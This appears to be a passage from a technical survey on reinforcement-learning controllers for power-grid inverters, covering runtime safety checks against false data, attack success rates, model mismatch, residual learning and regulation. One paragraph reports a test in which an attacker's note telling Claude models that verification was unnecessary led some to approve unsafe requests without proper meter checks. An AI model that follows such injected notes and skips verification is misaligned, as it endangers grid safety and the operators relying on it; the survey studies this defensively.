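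Widening the margin is a poor defence, because an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it. Using four readings from customers' smart meters helped far more than widening the margin. The 22% rejection rate for safe requests is high partly because the test contained only borderline cases. The check with recalculated voltages rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those more than 0.75% away.

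Xia derives three design rules. The first is to recalculate the final voltage from the independent readings. The check adds the predicted rise to each meter reading and approves the request only if every sum is at most 1.05 pu. Comparing the readings with the estimate works less well, because the attacker can limit changes in the estimate to a few places and to amounts that look like ordinary meter error. Including the readings in the estimate is no better, because the false data outweighs them. When this estimate and the direct calculation were set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the estimate let through 32% of unsafe requests and the direct calculation 8%.

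The second rule is to choose the meters and predict the voltage rise using information the attacker cannot change. If the check reads the meters where the estimate shows the highest voltages, the attacker can lower the estimate at the critical bus so that the check does not read the meter there. This attack raised approvals of unsafe requests from 3.2% to 15%. The check should instead read the meters where the request would raise the voltage most.

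The predicted rise was at first vulnerable to false reports. If the operator has limited a 100 kW plant to 20 kW, lifting the limit can add 80 kW. But if the plant falsely reports an output of 95 kW, a model that starts from this figure and stops at the plant's rating predicts an increase of only 5 kW. Attacks of this kind got 87% of unsafe requests past the check. Xia fixed this by calculating the increase from the operator's own limit, which is 20 kW in this example.

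The third rule is a trial step for cases where the utility's records may be wrong. The operator first applies a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the observed rise in voltage with the predicted rise. This does not help against false solar data, because the predicted rise is still roughly correct. It does help when a plant is recorded on the wrong phase, because the model then predicts a rise in the wrong place. In these cases, the ordinary check approved 42% of unsafe requests. Adding meter readings reduced this to 28%, and adding a trial step as well reduced it to 12%.

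Xia then designed attacks against the improved check and tried them on new cases with 143 unsafe requests. An attack aimed at the ordinary check got 11% of these requests past the improved one, and an attack aimed at the improved check got 20% past it. The second attack worked mainly by distorting the predicted rise, for example by making the model place an inverter on the wrong segment of its volt-var curve. Most of the violations that got through were small. Of the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, the check approved only 1.7% on average. But the attacker chose from only 18 candidate attacks per case, so a more thorough attacker might get more requests through.

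The method assumes that the attacker cannot alter the smart meters. In the example above, a meter that falsely read 1.036 pu would have led the check to approve the request, just as the false estimate did. The check also uses the utility's records to work out which phase a meter is on, so errors in those records can undermine the meters' independence.

The last part of the study tested large language models, three of Anthropic's Claude models, instead of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They could read the meters themselves and usually did. When the prompt had no verification rules and the attacker added no note, none of their decisions under false solar data caused a violation. Adding such rules did not help, as one model then partly approved a request that ended 0.04% above the limit. When the prompt had no rules and the attacker added a note saying verification was unnecessary,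 one model approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and another approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. An enforced check outside the agent blocked all three requests. In a separate test, two of the models received the check as a tool and used it in at least 93% of cases. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because almost all the remaining violations came from requests that the check itself had wrongly approved.

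### Are such checks fast enough for frequency control?

Xia's check takes only 0.2 milliseconds to compute, but reading smart meters on demand takes minutes. That delay is acceptable for export limits but not for frequency control. In the one-bus example, the frequency would pass 59.5 Hz in under a second if the inverters waited for the readings. The trial step is also too slow, because an inverter doesn't have time to see how the grid responds to a quarter of the required power.

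A frequency check has to use local measurements and finish within milliseconds. Output limits and the projection for a single inverter meet this requirement because they take only a few arithmetic operations. The barrier condition is just as quick to calculate, but it requires the power imbalance, which the inverter has to estimate from the rate of change of frequency. If the estimate takes 0.1 seconds, the frequency in the one-bus example falls by 0.075 Hz in that time with M = 8 seconds, and by 0.3 Hz with M = 2 seconds. The delay also affects stability. With M = 2 seconds and a response gain of 19, the longest tolerable delay was 0.17 seconds, and the check alone would use more than half of it.

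Extra frequency sensors at the same plant can provide independent evidence without the wait. With three sensors on separate circuits, the inverter could use the middle reading, and an attacker who falsified one sensor could not move the middle reading outside the range of the other two. This protects against false readings but not against an attacker who controls the inverter's software.

Slower checks can still protect a fast controller's settings. A new droop slope, volt-var curve or policy file can wait several minutes for a simulation, independent readings or a full verification run. Once the inverter has accepted the change, its response to a sudden loss of generation depends on what the engineers proved beforehand and on its simple built-in limits.

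## Choosing a learning method for a real grid

Before engineers can check a policy, an agent has to learn it, and the safety demands of a grid restrict where and how.

### Simulation, recorded data and imitation

Exploration on a live grid can push voltages out of range. If an inverter on a line with a reactance of 0.1 pu sets its reactive power at random between −0.44 and 0.44 pu, it moves the voltage by up to 0.044 pu in either direction. A bus voltage that would otherwise be 1.02 pu will sometimes exceed 1.05 pu, and several inverters exploring on the same feeder can push the voltage further.

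The benchmark in *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment* (Gao and Yu, 2022) gives an idea of how long this phase lasts. Its agents set transformer taps and capacitors every half hour on simulated feeders. Even after some training on past data, they started worse than the feeders' ordinary control rules and overtook them only after about 500 steps. On a real feeder, that would mean about ten days of worse control than before.

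Simulation removes this danger, but inaccurate models remain a problem. Gao and Yu note that most utilities lack accurate values even for the impedance of their lines, and that smart meters cover only part of many feeders.

In offline learning, the agent trains on recordings of what the existing controller did. Real recordings contain no model error, but they cover only the actions that the controller chose. In the benchmark's records for its 8,500-bus feeder, one capacitor stays disconnected for all 27,649 half-hour steps, although the agent is free to connect it. On the 13-bus feeder, capacitors switch on below 118 V and off above 122 V, so the records never show one switching on at 121 V. The agent's critic still estimates values for actions missing from the records, and training favours any action whose value it overestimates. An agent training on a live grid could correct the estimate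 by trying the action, but an offline agent cannot.

The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, but this also keeps it close to the controller it is meant to improve on. An agent trained on complete records may also rely on readings it will not have in operation, because smart meter readings often reach the utility only at the end of the day. In one version of the benchmark, the agent instead receives the previous day's reading for the same half hour.

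In imitation learning, the agent copies a better controller, often an optimiser that is too slow to use directly. The certified frequency controller for wind turbines learned this way. Imitation needs no exploration, but the copy inherits any mistake in the optimiser's model. Small copying errors can also add up. If the optimiser always keeps the voltage within 0.01 pu of nominal, a copy that lets it drift to 0.02 pu has no example to follow.

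### How wrong can a grid model be?

In their 2026 work on model mismatch, Mukherjee and colleagues simulated two versions of a 68-bus grid with synchronous generators and grid-forming inverters. One version represented the operator's model and the other the actual grid. In their example, the model had a droop of 1%, inertia of 1.2 pu and a damping coefficient of 0.15, while the actual grid had a droop of 2.1%, inertia of 0.7 pu and a damping coefficient of 0.05.

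Such differences can mislead an agent. In the two-inverter microgrid, a droop of 1% lowers the frequency by 0.3 Hz when each inverter delivers 50 kW. With a droop of 2.1%, the same load lowers it by 0.63 Hz. An agent trained with the 1% droop would respond as if each inverter were delivering 105 kW, more than its rating. The lower inertia also makes frequency start to fall about 70% faster than the model predicts.

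Mukherjee and colleagues kept the operator's model and trained neural networks to predict its error, which is added to the model's output to correct the forecast. The training data were 1,000 ten-second simulations of sudden load changes. They then changed the actual grid again and retrained the networks with only 50 new simulations, freezing the earlier layers and mixing in some of the old data to keep the networks accurate on the original grid. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error. "Transformer" here means a neural-network design, not the electrical device, and the LSTM is a recurrent network.

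| Quantity | Model alone | With transformer | Changed grid, model alone | Changed grid, transformer | Changed grid, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle (radians) | 0.147 | 0.017 | 0.177 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Frequency (Hz) | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.101 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Voltage (pu) | 0.0137 | 0.0014 | 0.0142 | 0.0030 | 0.0014 |

The transformer was the most accurate network on the original grid but the least accurate of the three tested on the changed grid. An engineer who expects the grid to keep changing should therefore compare networks both before and after adaptation.

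These results are a best case, because both grids are simulations and the paper describes only parameter differences between them. A real inverter may contain a control mode that the operator's model lacks. The correction also needs the first second of the measured mismatch before it can predict the rest. In the one-bus frequency example, over 90% of the frequency's fall happens in that second. The method is therefore better suited to predicting oscillations that build up over several seconds than to predicting how far the frequency will fall.

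The paper corrects forecasts and does not train a controller. Its network learned the mismatch while the existing controllers were running, so an agent trained on the corrected model may change the mismatch by responding differently. Training on a range of models, for example with droops from 1 to 2.1%, avoids relying on one correction, but the resulting policy will not suit any of them perfectly.

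### Online learning or a frozen policy

An agent that keeps learning soon differs from the version that engineers tested, so every proof about its weights must be repeated. A frozen policy stays the same as the tested version, but it can become unsafe when the grid changes, as the voltage controller with a gain of 15 did when a new supply route doubled the reactance.

A practical compromise is to freeze the policy in operation, retrain a copy offline and install the copy only after it passes the same checks. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend this for their error-predicting networks. They say an operator should test each updated version on disturbances left out of its training and compare it with the existing model. The 50 simulations they used for adaptation take little time to produce, but if a real grid has one informative disturbance a week, collecting 50 takes almost a year.

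Online learning can be compatible with a proof if it changes very little. Dong and Cui's inverters, for example, adjust only their gain, and only within a certified range, so they can respond to a changed feeder without waiting for a retrained policy.

### Full control or a bounded correction

In residual learning, the agent adds a limited correction to the output of a controller that engineers already trust:

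a = a_base + a_agent, with |a_agent| ≤ δ.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, used an optimiser as the base controller. They gave it a faulty feeder model, in which the resistance and reactance of every line were 1.5 times their true values (1.3 times on the largest feeder). The agent was trained to correct the resulting reactive power setpoints. Its initial weights made its average output almost zero, so the combined controller started out performing about as well as the optimiser alone, instead of acting at random.

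Each method's shortfall is the gap between its reward and that of an optimiser with a perfect model. The table shows how much smaller this was than the shortfall of an ordinary agent with full control.

| Feeder | Correction as wide as the full range | Correction half as wide | With a second, narrower correction on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 28% | 44% | 81% |
| 69 buses | 15% | 50% | 80% |
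| 118 buses | 55% | 75% | 78% |

(The paper's text has the shortfall falling "to" the percentages in the last two columns, but its own breakdown adds up only if it fell by them.)

Part of the gain came from starting with a reasonable answer, and part from searching a smaller range, where the critic's estimates were more accurate. But the range can be too small to reach the best setpoint. Performance peaked when the correction range was about 0.6 times as wide as the full range on the two smaller feeders, and about 0.3 times as wide on the largest. Because an engineer does not know the best width beforehand, Liu and colleagues added the second correction.

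By the end of training, the ordinary agent's shortfall was already small, so these percentages represent a modest improvement in practice, and the better start matters more. However, the learning curves in the paper come from test runs with the agent's randomness switched off. All 300 days of training took place on a simulated feeder. During training, the agent still added random variations to its corrections, which would have affected a real feeder, so residual learning reduced the danger of exploration but did not remove it.

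The bound δ makes it easy to calculate how far a bad correction can still move the voltage. Suppose the inverter's full range is −0.44 to 0.44 pu and the correction is limited to half that range, so δ = 0.22 pu. On a line with X = 0.1 pu, the worst correction moves the voltage by 0.022 pu. On the street with two inverters, two bad corrections in the same direction move the voltage at the end by 0.033 pu. If that is too much, the designer can reduce δ and accept a smaller improvement.

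A bounded correction can still make the voltage oscillate if the agent switches between the two extremes, so the sum of the two controllers has to meet the stability conditions. For example, if the base controller is an incremental rule with a gain of 8 and the stability limit is 20, the slope of the agent's correction must stay between −8 and 12. The monotone network could enforce this with a shifted slope limit. Bounding the correction also doesn't prevent errors in the base controller, which receives the same false readings as the agent during an attack.

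### When communication links fail

A central agent depends on communication links, so each inverter needs a local volt-var curve or another fallback in case a link fails. A purely local agent doesn't need these links, but it has no information about the rest of the feeder.

Agents that communicate with their neighbours fall between these two, and how they handle old messages matters a great deal. In the earlier street example, the middle inverter supplied 0.26 pu of its reactive power in response to the low voltage that the end inverter reported. If the link fails at that point and the voltage at the end of the street then recovers, a middle inverter that still uses the last report will keep supplying the 0.26 pu, needlessly raising the voltage at both inverters by 0.013 pu.

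The inverter can avoid this by discarding reports older than a few steps and responding only to its own reading. In this two-inverter example, the collective stability condition still holds without the report. With three or more inverters, losing one link can break the condition, so engineers have to check every combination of links that might fail, or build the controllers so that the condition holds for all of them.

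An agent like PowerNet's is harder to protect because its network takes a list of 64 numbers from each neighbour as input. Replacing a missing list with zeros may produce an input unlike any in training. The agent should therefore train with messages randomly missing, although it will then perform somewhat worse when every link works.

### Small networks for inverter hardware

A policy that replaces an inverter's fast control loops has to finish each calculation within a fraction of a millisecond, on a processor that also runs other tasks. Policy distillation reduces the computation by training a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher.

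In *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested distillation on a physical three-phase inverter that fed a load on its own, without a grid. The policy received the voltage errors, voltages and currents, and directly set the inverter's voltage command 10,000 times a second.

The teacher had 13,442 adjustable weights, and the two students had 2,687 and 487. Yang and colleagues estimated that a common signal processor would need 33 microseconds per calculation for the teacher, 6.5 for the larger student and 1.1 for the smaller one. The control cycle lasts 100 microseconds, so by this estimate even the teacher would fit. Distillation mainly leaves more time for measurement, protection and other tasks, and allows a cheaper processor.

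Yang and colleagues trained the student to copy the teacher, giving ten times the weight to moments when the voltage error was changing quickly. Equal weighting would have produced a poor student, because an inverter spends most of its time in steady operation and the few moments after a load change, which matter most, would hardly affect the average copying error.

In simulation, a sudden increase in load made the voltage overshoot by 2.1% with a conventional PI controller, 0.84% with the teacher, and 0.91% and 0.97% with the two students. However, the steady-state error rose from 0.05 V with the teacher to 0.49 V with the smaller student, so compression reduced steady-state accuracy more than speed of response. The next table shows the hardware results after the load's resistance fell from 200 to 50 ohms. Distortion is the share of unwanted higher frequencies in the wave.

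| Controller | Current distortion | Steady-state error | Imbalance between phases | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 5.41% | 0.19% | 0.29% | 2.8 microseconds |
| Model predictive control | 4.04% | 0.54% | 0.81% | 12.1 microseconds |
| Larger student | 3.26% | 0.39% | 0.58% | 1.2 microseconds |
| Smaller student | 3.38% | 0.44% | 0.66% | 1.2 microseconds |

The students produced a cleaner current than the PI controller, but they were about half as accurate in steady state and their phases were less balanced. The times come from powerful laboratory equipment, not the signal processor in the estimate. The two students took almost the same time although one has over five times as many weights, so fixed overheads probably accounted for most of the measured time.

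The experiment shows that a learned policy can run fast enough to control a real inverter. It did not test how that inverter behaves next to others, during a short circuit, or when its readings are false. The reward penalized any increase in an energy-like quantity, but this penalty does not prove that the system is stable. A student also needs its own verification, because a proof about the teacher does not cover errors the student makes in copying it. The smaller student is easier to verify because its 35 hidden units, compared with the teacher's 256, give a verifier far fewer cases to consider.

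### Human oversight

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) uses software in place of a human operator to correct the agent during training. Before each hourly action, the software calculates the voltages that the action would cause on a 13-node feeder. If any would leave the 5% band, it first tries switching a capacitor, then changes a battery's reactive power and finally its active power. To size the battery change, it divides the voltage error by the voltage change per unit of battery power. For example, if 0.1 pu of reactive power raises the voltage by 0.01 pu and the predicted voltage is 0.94 pu, the software adds 0.1 pu to reach the lower limit of 0.95 pu.

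Training moves each agent's policy towards the corrected action and gives the rejected action a lower reward. A separate mechanism raises the penalty for voltage violations while they persist. After training, the agents ran for 50 simulated days without corrections.

| Training method | Readings outside the voltage band | Largest deviation | Power loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation | 2.82% | 0.075 pu | 11.0 kW |
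| Soft actor-critic, a method that encourages exploration | 0.49% | 0.058 pu | 5.0 kW |
| Soft actor-critic with adjustable penalty | 0.41% | 0.061 pu | 5.4 kW |
| Corrections by fixed rules, reactive power only | 0.36% | 0.057 pu | 5.6 kW |
| Simulated operator and adjustable penalty | 0% | 0.049 pu | 4.4 kW |

The last agent had no violations, but its largest deviation was only 0.001 pu inside the limit, and fifty days without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6% of days. The correction software had an exact model of the feeder, which a real operator would not have. The paper does not report how well this software would have controlled the feeder by itself, and if it did as well as the trained agent, the feeder would not need an agent.

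A human operator could not replace the software in this role, because training requires far more corrections than a person can make. Once the controller is in use, an operator could review an hourly battery schedule but not a command every 0.05 seconds. Human oversight of fast controllers therefore has to apply to slower decisions, such as which policy to install, how wide its limits are and when to switch it off.

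Operators also need some idea of why an agent acts as it does. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that experts may hesitate to trust a complex model where reliability is crucial, and lists methods for explaining its recommendations. One is the counterfactual explanation, which shows how a different input would have changed the output. For example, it might show that an agent would have supplied 0.3 pu less reactive power if a single meter had read 0.98 pu instead of 0.94 pu, which would give the operator a good reason to check that meter.

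### Matching requirements to methods

Several of these methods can be combined. For example, a small monotone network might imitate an optimiser and supply only a bounded correction.

| Requirement | Suitable method | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Proven voltage stability on a feeder whose reactance has a known upper limit | Local monotone networks with slope limits | Some capacity goes unused because inverters cannot help distant buses |
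| Frequency stability despite uncertain inertia | Monotone response to local frequency | No guarantee of how far frequency falls or how long batteries last |
| Close coordination between inverters | Communicating agents that meet the collective condition, or a central agent above local curves | Dependence on links, and more ways in for false data |
| No accurate model, but long records of operation | Offline learning that stays close to recorded actions | Little improvement beyond what the old controller tried |
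| Decisions of optimiser quality in milliseconds | Imitation learning | The optimiser's model errors, plus a separate stability proof |
| Improvement on a controller that already works | Residual learning with a fixed bound | A smaller bound limits both the harm and the benefit |
| A grid that changes often | A frozen policy with regular offline retraining | A policy that is out of date between updates |
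| Control inside the inverter's fast loops | A small distilled network | Lower steady-state accuracy and a new round of verification |
| Joint training with partners who may be compromised | Byzantine-resilient learning | More participants or links, and less influence for unusual but honest ones |
| False readings in operation | Adversarial training and an independent runtime check | Extra control actions and delay, and no proof against untested attacks |

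The requirements rule out a large network that takes full control of an inverter and keeps learning on a live grid, because its behaviour changes after every check and no trusted controller limits its mistakes. For fast voltage or frequency support, a small, frozen local policy with a built-in stability condition is the most defensible starting point. Larger networks and central agents are easier to justify for slower tasks, such as hourly battery scheduling, which leave time for simulation and independent readings.

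### From laboratory tests to operating grids

The studies of residual learning and simulated operators used only simulation. The microgrid agents that corrected false setpoints also ran against a real-time simulator. Yang and colleagues' students controlled a real inverter, but not one connected to a grid. None of these tests had an agent control voltage or frequency on an operating feeder.

Grid operators use machine learning for other tasks. As of August 2025, ERCOT lists two uses on its own system. One tool forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects anomalies in market prices. A poor forecast can lead to a bad decision, but neither tool sends voltage or frequency references to an inverter, so they provide little evidence of how a learned controller would behave.

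A cautious field trial could begin by running the agent on live readings while the existing controller stays in control. Engineers would compare the two outputs but not carry out the agent's commands. This would reveal missing data, late readings and obviously wrong commands, but not instability, because the agent's commands would not affect its next reading. If an agent had a gain of 25 on the line with X = 0.1 pu, its commands would appear to be in the right direction every time, and it would start to oscillate only after it took control.

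The next stage could therefore let the agent adjust reactive power by up to, say, 0.02 pu at each of a few inverters, which would move the voltage on that line by at most 0.002 pu per inverter. Engineers could widen the bound as long as the measured response matched the model. They would also need to disconnect communication links and switch to the fallback controller on purpose during the trial, because a long quiet period would not test how the system handles either event.

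### Rules and guidance on AI

In the United States, most of the binding rules for a learned controller apply to any controller. The owner of a large inverter-based plant must meet the ride-through standard PRC-029-1 whatever software the plant runs. NERC's cybersecurity standards also apply regardless of software. One of them, CIP-003-11, is mandatory for the owners and operators it covers because FERC approved it under the Federal Power Act. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but it is only advisory.

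Guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) covers AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Wills explains in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* that the guidance sets out four principles, beginning with understanding AI and considering how to use it. The guidance is not binding by itself, but a utility could write parts of it into a supplier contract.

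The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. Once the high-risk duties apply, the supplier of such a system will have to manage its risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and make it resistant to errors and manipulation. The organisation that uses it will have to follow the supplier's instructions and assign people to oversee it.

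Whether a learned inverter controller counts as a safety component depends on its job. The Act defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, its introductory text more narrowly describes systems that protect the installation but are not needed for it to function. A learned runtime check that blocks dangerous commands fits both descriptions, while an agent that only trims power losses within fixed limits probably fits neither. A voltage agent whose failure could trip a neighbourhood's inverters is harder to classify, because it may fit the definition but is also part of the feeder's normal operation.
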